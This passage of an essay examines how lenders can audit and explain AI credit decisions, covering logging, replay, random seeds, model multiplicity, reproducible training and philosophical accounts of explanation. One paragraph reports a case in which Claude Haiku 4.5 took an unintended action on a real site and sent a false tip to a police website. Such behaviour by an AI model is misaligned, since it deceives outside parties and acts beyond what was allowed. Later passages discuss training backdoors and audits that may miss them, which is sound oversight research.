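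Privacy limits what the bank can keep, and for how long. An exact replay requires a record of the applicant's income, debts and late payments. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the shared log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. The bank can then delete the fuller record and leave the chain of hashes intact, though nobody can replay the decision afterwards. The bank also has to add a long random number to short values such as the debt ratio before hashing them, or anyone could find them by hashing every possible value.

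Without logs, investigators can recover only fragments. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. The method cannot recover a tool call that left no text, and someone has to install it before anything goes wrong.

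A log is also useful only if somebody reads it. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In a July case that Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". AI companies normally keep transcripts of their evaluations, so the problem was probably that nobody read them in time. The bank could reduce this risk by having software flag certain events, such as an agent retrying a blocked action in another way, for a person to read the same day.

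### Whether the record must fix the outcome

On a strict view, a system is auditable only if anyone who reruns a decision from its record must get the same result. The argument is that an auditor wants to know whether C's denial came from the approved procedure. If the record is compatible with both denial and approval, then something outside the record determined the outcome. That may have been chance, but it may also have been an employee or a swapped model.

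This is largely right for a dispute about one decision. Suppose the bank kept everything except the seed. The auditor could establish that C had a 60 percent chance of denying the application, but might not be able to tell whether C denied it or an employee changed C's approval to a denial. The rest of the record could look the same in both cases. With the seed, the auditor can reproduce the draw of 0.37 and confirm that C itself produced the denial.

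The strict view does not work as a general definition of auditability, because being able to rerun a decision is neither sufficient nor necessary for auditing it. System A's record fully determines its outcome, but an auditor who cannot find the bank's written policy cannot tell whether 40 was the right limit. Many audits also don't need a rerun. For example, a signed and timestamped approval can show whether a person approved the $80 refund before the agent paid it, even if the agent would act differently when rerun.

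*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Its language-model agents can only propose changes, and a fixed program accepts or rejects each proposal and writes exactly one log entry about it. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The program accepts whichever proposal comes first and rejects the other, logging the rule it would have broken. An auditor can check every decision the program makes without being able to predict or reproduce the agents' proposals. The guarantee covers only the written rules, so a badly written rule still produces bad decisions.

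Frequencies can also serve as evidence. Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring an agent's behaviour over many runs wherever variation is expected. How much this reveals depends on the number of decisions examined. Suppose an employee secretly turns 5 percent of C's approvals into denials. Among 1,000 applications like the example, expected denials rise from 600 to 620, which is well within chance variation. Among 10,000, they rise from 6,000 to 6,200, about four standard deviations above what C should produce, which gives the auditor good reason to investigate. The auditor still would not know which 200 of the denied applicants should have received loans.

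Pakhomov and Nijkamp sensibly ask anyone who relies on a replay to state whether the claim needs an exact match or only matching frequencies, and then to measure that match against the original system. They also note that exact replay may be unavailable for provider-hosted models. A bank that rents C this way could ask the provider to sign each output. The signature would show that no employee had altered the verdict, but not which model produced it.

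## Randomness in training and models that disagree

System B draws no random numbers when it scores an application, so the bank can store its weights and reproduce the score of 0.5001 indefinitely. But the training run that produced those weights involved many random choices. If the bank had run the same training program on the same records again, the new network might have scored the applicant at 0.48 and approved the loan.

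### Where chance enters training

Before training, developers split the records, usually at random, into a training set and a test set. The program then sets the network's weights to small random values, shuffles the training records and works through them in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch. Many programs also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on only a few of them.

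The way data is split for training can by itself determine the decision in a case. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites research in which adding or removing one person's record radically changed the prediction for someone else.

Hardware also adds variation, because the order of floating-point additions affects their rounding errors. These errors can build up during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

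Setting a seed does not control all of this. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the random numbers in a large run also depend on how the software schedules work across machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different streams of random numbers from the same seed.

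### Ten versions of system B

Model multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models decide individual cases differently. "Equally accurate" usually means within a small margin of the best model's accuracy, such as one percentage point.

Suppose the bank trains B ten times with different seeds, and each version decides 900 of the same 1,000 test applications correctly. Seven versions deny our applicant and three approve.

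One measure of multiplicity is ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two of the models disagree. This applicant is one such case. Another measure is pairwise agreement, the chance that two models picked at random give the same verdict. Ten versions form 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on denial and 3 agree on approval, so pairwise agreement for this applicant is 24 ÷ 45, or 53 percent.

Ambiguity and pairwise agreement can give very different impressions of how much models disagree. If all ten versions make the same 100 mistakes, they never disagree, but if each makes a different 100 mistakes, exactly one version disagrees with the other nine on every application. Ambiguity is then 100 percent, while pairwise agreement is still 80 percent because only 9 of the 45 pairs disagree on each application. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism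 Risk Assessment*, prove that spreading the errors evenly like this gives the lowest possible agreement. Adding models to the comparison can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how much the applicant's denial depended on chance. After seven denials in ten, the probability that a fresh training run would deny the loan could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. A hundred runs, which are practical for a network as small as B, would narrow that range to within about nine points of the observed rate.

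Unlike C's 0.6, which applies afresh to every application, this probability describes chance that entered only once, during training.

### How often equally good models disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), the classic study, examined simple linear models that predict reoffending, using data on defendants whom the American risk tool COMPAS had assessed. One model within 1 percent of the best accuracy changed the prediction for 17 percent of people. Overall, 44 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one model within that margin. For violent reoffending, the share was 72.9 percent among African-Americans and 37.2 percent among Caucasians. These figures come from a deliberate search for the models that disagree most, so retrained models may usually disagree much less.

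Singh and Castillo found less disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring rules of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. Most disagreements involved people close to the threshold, but the rules gave very different weights to the same facts. Agreement may have been high partly because every rule had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

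In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in groups of 100 to find out which kind of randomness matters most. Within each group, they varied either one source of randomness (the initial weights, the data order or dropout) or all three. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets.

On the tabular data, varying only the initial weights produced about as much disagreement as varying everything, while networks that differed only in data order or dropout mostly agreed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ambiguity reached about 50 percent, although the networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ambiguity was typically below 20 percent. The 50 percent figure counts every photograph on which even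 one network in a large group dissents, and the networks chose among ten labels, so a bank comparing two versions of a yes-or-no model should expect a much lower figure.

Equally good models also differ in their explanations. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input and applied attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. They measured how many of the top-scoring parts the two networks shared. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied. Two versions of B might therefore both deny the applicant, but the top reason could be the debt ratio for one and the late payment for the other.

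Some of this disagreement comes from the attribution method, which may also use random numbers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separated the two causes for SHAP, a common attribution method, by varying the model's seed and SHAP's seed in turn. The model's seed usually made more difference on small data sets, including one of German credit records, while SHAP's seed made more difference on two larger ones. More data may therefore make the models rely on more similar features, but a single SHAP run can still be misleading.

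Model type also affects the reasons given for a prediction, and more data does not change this. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. Audits typically report the attributions of the selected model without checking whether another accurate model would give different ones.

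### Repeating a training run

If the bank could repeat B's training exactly, it could at least prove where the weights came from. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn made training exactly repeatable on a much larger scale. They trained their model, Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in about a month, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. Anyone can repeat any step of the training and get the same result to the last bit, whether on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip or an Apple chip.

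For this to work, different chips have to add numbers in the same order and follow the same conventions. Some programs round once when they compute *a* × *b* + *c* and others round twice, so Gensyn's software always rounds twice. Apple's chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so the software makes the other chips do so too. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the stream, so the millionth number is the same however many chips share the work. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of chips either.

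Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the state of training) every 100 steps. An auditor can rerun one step on a single machine, doing the work of the 48 chips one after another, and compare the result with the published hash. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-chip server, a typical step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes, and the whole run would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

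Exact repeatability made training much slower. Without hashing, standard software trained the same architecture 6.8 times as fast on one server and 5.2 times as fast on six. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, standard software was about 6.7 times as fast on six servers. Open-1B also used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of its work, while the standard software used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the standard software was 12.2 times as fast on one server. Partly because training was so slow, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks against OLMo's 31.9.

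Repeating a run on the same type of chip takes much less computing time. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a client's data. In November 2026 the paper reported replaying 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a 7-billion-weight model, exact repeatability and record-keeping together lengthened training by 13 to 50 percent, with larger increases for longer texts.

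In ReplayAudit, the training company stores regular checkpoints and a hashed record of every step, then seals them all. The auditor draws the steps to check only after this, so the company cannot prepare for those steps. Each checkpoint must include the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and the optimizer's running averages, which affect the size of the next adjustment. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the company had reported that the weights did not change in that step but they changed in the replay.

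### What an auditor can prove

A successful replay proves that the recorded state after a training step follows from the previous state, the declared data and the declared settings. Replay could expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples are enough to plant one, so approximate checks of a training run could miss it.

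Checking a sample of steps can miss it too. By Xia and colleagues' formula, an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of selecting a bad step if there is only one, and a 41 percent chance of selecting at least one if there are ten. They tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual records. The time needed for a 90 percent chance of selecting a faulty step fell by 49 to 67 percent when the faults were wrongly large adjustments, but rose by 38 percent when they were skipped adjustments. They set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have.

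Replay also cannot show that the developer trained the model only once. A bank could train ten versions of B and publish an accurate record of the one it preferred, unless it committed to its training seed beforehand, as in a verifiable lottery.

For frontier models, outsiders can do almost none of this, because developers rarely publish the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Hatta adds that even with full disclosure of the ingredients, someone who rebuilds a model may not get identical weights. DeepSeek's batch-invariant training kernels suggest that a large developer may be able to repeat its own training on its own chips with less overhead than Gensyn's, but this would not help an auditor who lacks the data. Multiplicity is also impractical to measure. The bank can train B a hundred times, but it would be too expensive to retrain a frontier model that many times to learn how often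 C's probability of denial would have been 0.4 instead of 0.6.

### Whether an arbitrary verdict wrongs anyone

The applicant could complain that the random starting weights determined the decision, and that three equally good versions of B would have approved the loan. Jain and colleagues draw on a serious philosophical argument that a single bank wrongs nobody by deciding this way.

The case depends on what "arbitrary" means. B applies the same calculation to everyone, so its decision is neither unpredictable nor free of rules. The decision might be arbitrary in the sense that it serves the bank's own goals badly, but the bank does not owe it to applicants to maximize its profit efficiently, and an equally accurate model would serve that goal no better. If the bank had rejected the applicant because of race, or had broken a promise about its criteria, the wrong would be the discrimination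 or the broken promise.

On this view, the moral problem begins when many lenders use the same model, or models trained on the same data. A person whom one bank would have turned away by chance is then turned away everywhere, and losing all access to credit is a harm that needs justification. The remedy is to make the lenders' decisions less uniform, for instance by picking one of several equally good models at random for each decision. If three banks each picked independently from the ten versions of B, the probability that all three would deny the applicant would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

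The best reply is that many people have no other bank to go to. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that arbitrariness is a significant concern wherever people lack equivalent alternatives, as in law and medicine, where a single decision may settle the matter. A court or welfare office also owes people reasons for its decisions, which a private lender may not. Arbitrary treatment may also fall unequally. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that its likelihood depended on which group of people a text was about. The case for the bank is therefore convincing for one lender among many, but not for a public body with a monopoly.

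### Allocating scarce goods by lottery

Jain and colleagues go further and argue that fairness often requires randomness when there is not enough of something for everyone who deserves it. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51 and 49 percent. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance at all, despite an almost equal claim. A weighted lottery gives both a chance and favours the stronger claim.

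Their second argument is that the scores are uncertain. A strict cut-off treats small differences between predictions as if they were real, and it makes the same mistakes about the same people each time.

A weighted lottery would sometimes give the kidney to a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival instead of one with a 99 percent chance, an objection Jain and colleagues take from the philosopher Brad Hooker. They respond by limiting the lottery to claims near the cut-off. Stronger claims succeed automatically, and weaker ones fail.

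They tested this on Swiss records from 2003. The aim was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk were selected, the prediction was right for about 63 percent of them. Allocating half of the places by a lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

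Another version uses multiplicity directly. In it, 11 models were trained on different samples of the data. Everyone whom all the models selected received a place, and everyone else entered a lottery weighted by the share of models that selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 percent of the places, with a loss of 0.2 points. Under a similar rule, our applicant would enter the lottery with a weight of 0.3.

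This argument applies to loans only if the bank has a fixed amount to lend. Otherwise applicants do not compete, and a denial may protect someone from a debt they cannot repay. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately.

Singh and Castillo add that the people involved often dislike random decisions. For prisoners, they propose using whichever of the equally good models gives the lowest risk score, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. On their test data, this policy was right for 71.2 percent of people, compared with 64.6 percent for ordinary scoring rules of the same type, partly because most people do not reoffend. It also missed 31 percent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary rules. The same policy would approve B's loan, because three of the ten versions do. The bank would have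 to fix the number of versions in advance, since each extra version can turn a denial into an approval but never the reverse.

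## What counts as explaining a determined outcome and a chance outcome

With a complete record, the bank can establish what each system did, including every random draw. Whether it can also explain the denial depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about that for decades, mostly using examples from physics and medicine, and they disagree most about chance events.

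Salmon (1978) imagined having the knowledge of Laplace's demon, a super-intelligence that knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. An engineer who can replay system B bit for bit has this kind of knowledge about B. The engineer can predict any score B will produce but may still have nothing useful to tell the applicant.

### Deriving what had to happen

Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that we explain a determined event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Every premise must be true and needed for the deduction.

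The explanation of System A's decision meets this standard. System A denies every application with debt payments above 40 percent of income, and this applicant's payments are 43 percent of income. The denial follows from these two facts, and the applicant can check both the number and the logic.

A valid deduction can fail to explain its conclusion. In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, Peter Railton (1978) notes that if the weather turns bad whenever the barometer falls, we can deduce bad weather from a falling barometer, but the falling barometer does not cause it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills. Nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he will not, but the pills are not the reason.

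Both mistakes are easy to make when explaining loan decisions. Suppose everyone who applied from one street last year happened to have debt payments above 40 percent. It would be true that A denied everyone on that street, but A does not use addresses. A letter that cited the late payment would repeat the mistake with the pills, since A uses only unpaid defaults. Someone who sees only A's decisions cannot easily tell a rule from a coincidence, so any method that explains a model by fitting simple rules to its outputs risks mistaking a coincidence for a rule.

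For system B, the full deduction exists, but nobody can read it. The short version is that B denies any file that scores 0.5 or above, and this one scored 0.5001. Explaining why the file scored 0.5001 requires a deduction with every weight in the network as a premise. Railton thinks a good explanation should reveal the mechanism behind a law as well as the law itself, but for B that mechanism is the same unreadable arithmetic.

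David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of those has causes of its own, so nobody states the whole history. Lewis thinks explanation comes in degrees, and that philosophers were wrong to look for a correct unit of it. B's applicant can therefore have a good explanation that leaves out nearly all the arithmetic, as long as what it includes is true.

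Information about what did not cause an outcome also helps explain it. If a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, someone who calls this "just coincidence" is telling us that no plot was among the recent causes. Similarly, a bank that establishes that B's score did not depend on the applicant's age has explained a little of the decision.

### When the outcome might have been different

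When laws make an event only probable, Hempel required its explanation to show that the event was to be expected. Railton takes this to mean "practical certainty". Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, puts Hempel's minimum at a probability above 0.5. C's denial, at 0.6, exceeds that minimum but falls well short of practical certainty. An approval, at 0.4, would meet neither standard, so Hempel would have to call it inexplicable.

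Railton uses the example of a patient, Jones, to show that under Hempel's account, whether an outcome has an explanation can depend on what the doctor happens to know. Jones has infectious mononucleosis and develops swollen glands, as about 99 percent of patients do, and that figure explains the swelling. Suppose the doctor then learns that Jones once had the disease without any swelling, and that such patients have a 90 percent chance of avoiding it again. Hempel requires an explanation to use the narrowest class that current knowledge supports, so the 99 percent figure no longer explains the swelling, and nothing replaces it.

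Richard Jeffrey and Salmon rejected the demand that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. Jeffrey's *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969) argues that what we understand is the chance process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Sober supports them with an example from genetics. Two parents who each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B have a child with two copies of A. The chance of this was only 25 percent, but the way parents pass on genes still explains it.

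Under Salmon's alternative standard, relevance, the facts that explain an outcome are the ones that change its probability. The title of Shalizi's book review, *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, sums up the idea. In C's case, the debt ratio belongs in the explanation if a different ratio would change the 0.6. The applicant's shoe size presumably doesn't belong, because it wouldn't affect that probability.

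Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain. He thought we could explain these in Hempel's way. Railton sees no reason for the exception. If a random wheel has 99 red stops and one black stop, whatever explains a stop on red explains a stop on black equally well.

On Railton's own account, we first deduce the chance of the event and then add that the event happened. An atom of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a particular atom decays within a year is about one in 6.5 billion. Quantum theory yields that chance. When an atom does decay, we can give the theory, the chance and the fact that it came about, and there is nothing more to say. For C, the explanation would run as follows:

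1. Given this file and this paragraph, C's weights and settings always produce a 0.6 chance of "deny".
2. C had this file and this paragraph.
3. C therefore had a 0.6 chance of denying the loan.
4. (And it did.)

After an approval, only the last line would change.

The dispute continues. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, sided with Hempel on high probability while accepting most of the critics' points. Woodward (2025) rejects the whole category in its title, *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*. Woodward discusses a schema that gives the probability of a kind of event and then places the case within that kind. A bank that wrote "C denies 60 percent of files like yours" would follow this schema but explain very little, because it would leave out what produced the 60 percent. Railton's account is better in this respect because it starts from the mechanism.

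However, Railton's account covers only genuine chance: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." A pseudo-random generator involves no chance once its seed is set. The draw determines whether C denies or approves this file, so Railton would reject the first line of the explanation above as false. Strictly speaking, C's denial was determined and can be deduced as briefly as A's, since the draw of 0.37 was below 0.6.

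The 0.6 is still informative. Sober allows objective probabilities between 0 and 1 even when the underlying process is deterministic. This is easy to accept for C because its draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 60 percent of that range leads to denial, whether or not anyone knows the seed. C's decision therefore has two correct descriptions, one that includes the draw as an input and one that leaves it out.

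### Why this verdict and not the other

People who ask why a bank denied their loan usually want to know why the bank denied it rather than approving it. Lewis holds that someone who asks this kind of question wants to know how the causal history of what happened differs from the causal history the alternative would have had. For example, he explains that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would have been a cause of going to Oxford too, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead of Oxford.

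With a genuinely random event, there is no such difference, since the same causes could have led to either outcome. Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened but never why it happened rather than its alternative, however unequal the probabilities were. This applies to C if we leave out the draw, because the file, the paragraph, the weights and the settings would have been exactly the same if the outcome had been an approval.

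*Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (Hitchcock 1999) calls this compromise untenable. It argues that if we can explain an outcome that nothing determined, we can also explain why it happened rather than another. As Sober states Hitchcock's condition, a factor is relevant to "why this rather than that?" if it changes the probability of "this", given that one of the two happens. Suppose C would have denied the same file with probability 0.45 without the late payment. The late payment raised the probability to 0.6, so it is part of the answer.

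Sober finds the condition too weak, because anything that changes the probability of denial also changes the probability of approval. If C had drawn "approve", the late payment would also have met the condition, yet nobody would say that C approved the loan because of a late payment. Sober requires the cited factors to cause the outcome and to make it more probable than the alternative. Three invented cases show the difference.

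| Chance of denial without the late payment | Chance of denial with it | Verdict drawn | Is the late payment relevant? (Hitchcock) | Does the file, with its late payment, explain the verdict over its alternative? (Sober) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.6 | Deny | Yes | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | Approve | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Deny | Yes | No |

The last applicant had a 70 percent chance of approval and was refused by chance. Sober compares such cases to paresis, a complication of advanced syphilis. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, but most of them never do, so syphilis does not explain why a patient got paresis rather than escaping it. A letter citing the late payment would give this applicant a real cause but conceal that C usually approves such files.

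Sober's rule is safer for a bank, although its sharp line at 0.5 is awkward because 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same. Sober also suggests measuring how well something explains a contrast by subtracting one probability from the other, but warns that a single number may not capture explanatory power. By that measure, C's file scores 0.2 (0.6 minus 0.4), a file with a 0.99 chance of denial would score 0.98, and any decision by A or B scores 1.

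An applicant may also ask why their outcome differed from another person's. Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011) treats this as a separate kind of question, because both people could have had the same outcome. To answer it, we have to apply the same generalisation to both cases. For example, system A denied our applicant at 43 percent and approved a neighbour at 38 percent because its limit is 40 percent. But if system C receives two identical files and denies only one, no generalisation about files can explain the difference. If the rest of the set-up was also the same, only the random draws differed.

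### The reasons, the draw and the policy

The bank could explain C's denial by citing the factors that set the probability at 0.6, the draw of 0.37, or its policy of drawing verdicts at random.

The draw looks like the best candidate for explaining the denial. If we add "the seed was 42" to an otherwise complete record, the denial follows with certainty, as Hempel's standard for determined events requires. The seed raises the probability of denial from 0.6 to 1, so it is relevant in Salmon's sense. The draw also answers the contrastive question of why the outcome was denial rather than approval, because a draw of 0.7 would have led to approval. Sober accepts explanations of this type. For example, if two gang members toss a coin to decide who will rob a bank, the result may explain why Willy, rather than Sue, robbed it.

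But the seed is not a *reason* for the denial, in the sense of a consideration that counts in favour of denying the loan. The generator would have produced 0.37 at that point in its stream whatever the applicant's file contained. The number has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay, and the applicant can't correct it or do anything to get a better one next time.

The seed also gives no information about other cases. Sober imagines 1,000 draws from an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest red. A deterministic explanation of the results might need 1,000 separate physical accounts, while the contents of the urn cover all the draws at once. Similarly, 1,000 seeds could complete the causal account of 1,000 loan decisions without showing the bank how much a late payment affects C's decisions.

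The reasons have to come from the file and the lending instructions, and they explain only the 0.6 probability of denial. That probability depends on the paragraph C sampled. The probability of denial given the file alone is the share of denials over many complete runs, which could be well above or below 0.6.

The policy of drawing the verdict at random is easy to overlook because it applies to everyone. Its effect depends on whether an applicant's chance of denial is above or below 0.5. If C had written the same paragraph and then taken the higher-scoring verdict, it would still have denied our applicant, so the draw only added a chance of approval. The same rule would have approved an applicant with a 0.3 chance of denial. If the draw denies that applicant, they lose the loan because the bank let a random number decide, and they deserve to hear why it did. The bank might justify the draw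 as a fair way to share out a fixed budget, but not by saying that it was the default setting.

The cause to mention first depends on who is asking. In Lipton's example, a peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock enough food. An applicant will usually want to know what information in their file counted against them. An engineer investigating why a rerun gave a different result may need to know the random draw, and a regulator may care more about the policy.

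### What to require of an explanation

Lewis lists seven ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false or insufficient, and the explainer may have had no good grounds for giving it. The listener may know it already, want a different part of the history, or have trouble taking it in. The explainer may also fail to correct a false belief the listener already holds. This list and the disputes about chance suggest five criteria for explanations of AI decisions.

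| Criterion | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The factors it names in fact produced the output | "A denied the loan because of a late payment" |
| Contrastive | It shows what favoured this verdict over the alternative | "You have debts", which is also true of many successful applicants |
| Intelligible | Its reader can follow it | A printout of B's weights |
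| Stable | Explaining the same decision again does not give a conflicting answer | The main reason for B's denial is the debt ratio on Monday and the late payment on Tuesday |
| Honest about probability | For a chance outcome, it gives the odds and mentions the draw | "Your debts left C no choice" |

A contrastive explanation must show why one outcome occurred rather than another, and a relevant fact may not be enough to do that. Gijsbers discusses an essay prize that Kate won and Frank did not. Saying that Kate wrote a good essay does not explain why she won and he didn't, because Frank may have written a good one too. The explanation must include that hers was better. For the same reason, A's applicant needs to know the limit of 40 as well as the figure of 43.

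Readers differ in what they find intelligible, so one decision may need several explanations. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further, arguing that if "because" conveys that one thing depends on another, several typical features of explanations follow just from how people converse.

Explanations can be stable even if their wording differs. As Lewis points out, one person can blame the crash on the bald tyre and another on the drunk driver without disagreeing, since both causes belong to the history. Two accounts of B's denial conflict only if they cannot both be true, as when each names a different factor as the most important. The criterion applies to repeated explanations of one decision, not to repeated runs of C, because each run is a separate event with its own causes and may have different reasons.

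Lewis argues that an explanation should show that an event was bound to happen, or at least likely, only if that is true. He is replying to philosophers who want explanations to show this, and his reason is that an explanation is no better for telling people what they hope to hear. Explanations should therefore be honest about probability. A bank may be tempted to make C's denial sound inevitable because applicants would probably accept it more readily, but that would make the explanation worse.

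An explanation must first be faithful to how the decision was made. If a bank attributed every denial to "insufficient creditworthiness," its explanations would be perfectly stable and easy to understand, whatever the actual reasons for each denial. The other criteria are useful for choosing among the faithful explanations, since there are always many.

### Whether the human standard is enough

One objection is that these criteria are stricter than the ones we apply to people. A loan officer cannot replay a decision either, might have decided differently on another day, and sometimes gives reasons that had little to do with the outcome. The appeals on which language models contradicted themselves had also divided the judges. On this view, an AI system should only have to explain its decisions as well as a competent person does.

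The objection is right about replay, since none of the philosophical accounts makes it a condition of explanation. Lewis notes that if current physics is correct, chance plays a part in almost everything, including history and daily life, and we explain such events anyway. An exact replay can help test an explanation of C's denial, but the explanation can be true without one.

The contrast problem also arises for human choices in the debate about free will. Suppose nothing determined whether Jane would vacation in Hawaii or Colorado. McCall and Lowe discuss Levy's argument that no reasons could then explain why she chose Hawaii rather than Colorado. They reply that deliberation is a third possibility besides compulsion and luck. Anton, in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, also denies that undetermined actions have to be random. Elzein notes that philosophers still dispute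 whether contrastive explanations require determinism.

If these replies succeed, they help the loan officer but not C. The officer's deliberation ends in a decision, but C's paragraph produces only two probabilities, and a number unrelated to the paragraph then determines the verdict. Few banks would accept an officer who wrote a careful memo and then rolled a die to decide, and that behavior would not be ordinary human inconsistency.

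If the replies fail, people may be in much the same position as C, but the bank still knows more about C than about a loan officer. Nobody can measure how likely the officer was to deny the loan that afternoon, so the bank can't be blamed for not reporting it. The bank can calculate C's probabilities from the logits. It can also remove the late payment from the file and run C again, whereas an officer asked to reconsider will remember the first decision. The bank should use this evidence about C even though it can't get the same evidence about an officer.

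Scale is another reason to ask for more. An officer's odd prejudice affects only the applications that officer handles, while a fault in C affects every application the bank receives. Because C cannot answer for a decision or lose a job over it, as an officer can, someone at the bank has to take responsibility for C's decisions and needs to know how C makes them.

If C makes fewer mistakes than the officers, and the bank gives it up because higher standards make explanations too expensive, some applicants will be worse off. This is a sensible reason to spend less on explaining small decisions than mortgages. It does not justify hiding the odds, because C computes the two probabilities anyway and the bank only has to store and report them.

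## Explaining a fixed computation

System B's score and a language model's logits for a single token both come from fixed arithmetic that is too long for anyone to read. The bank can avoid the problem by choosing a model with very little arithmetic. Otherwise it has to change the file and see how B's score responds, or look inside the network for steps a person can follow.

### Models short enough to read

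System A's rule trace is already a faithful explanation, but a readable model can be more refined than a list of rules. An explainable boosting machine looks up a score for each fact in the file and adds the scores together. Suppose the applicant has also spent 18 months in the current job. The model might start at −1.2, then add 0.7 for a debt ratio of 43, 0.4 for one late payment and 0.1 for the short time in the job, for a total of 0. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total)) converts this to a 0.5 probability of default. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such models among the remedies for unstable explanations, because the explanation consists of the numbers the model added up.

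The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to unreadable ones. An explanation that is simpler than the network must disagree with it somewhere. If it never did, the bank could use the explanation in place of the network. Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful facts. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. When many different models are equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple.

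The argument is weaker for raw text, images and sound, where a single word or pixel means little by itself. No table of points could do C's job of reading a file in plain English. Zhou and colleagues say that even for tabular data, lenders moved to complex models for accuracy, since these capture combinations of facts that simpler models miss. If B decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and a table of points only 880, 20 more people get the wrong decision under the table, and a clear explanation does not make up for a loan wrongly denied. The gap in accuracy varies by task, so the bank should train a readable model alongside B and compare the two. If the readable model is just as accurate, the bank has little reason to use B.

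### Dividing the score among the facts

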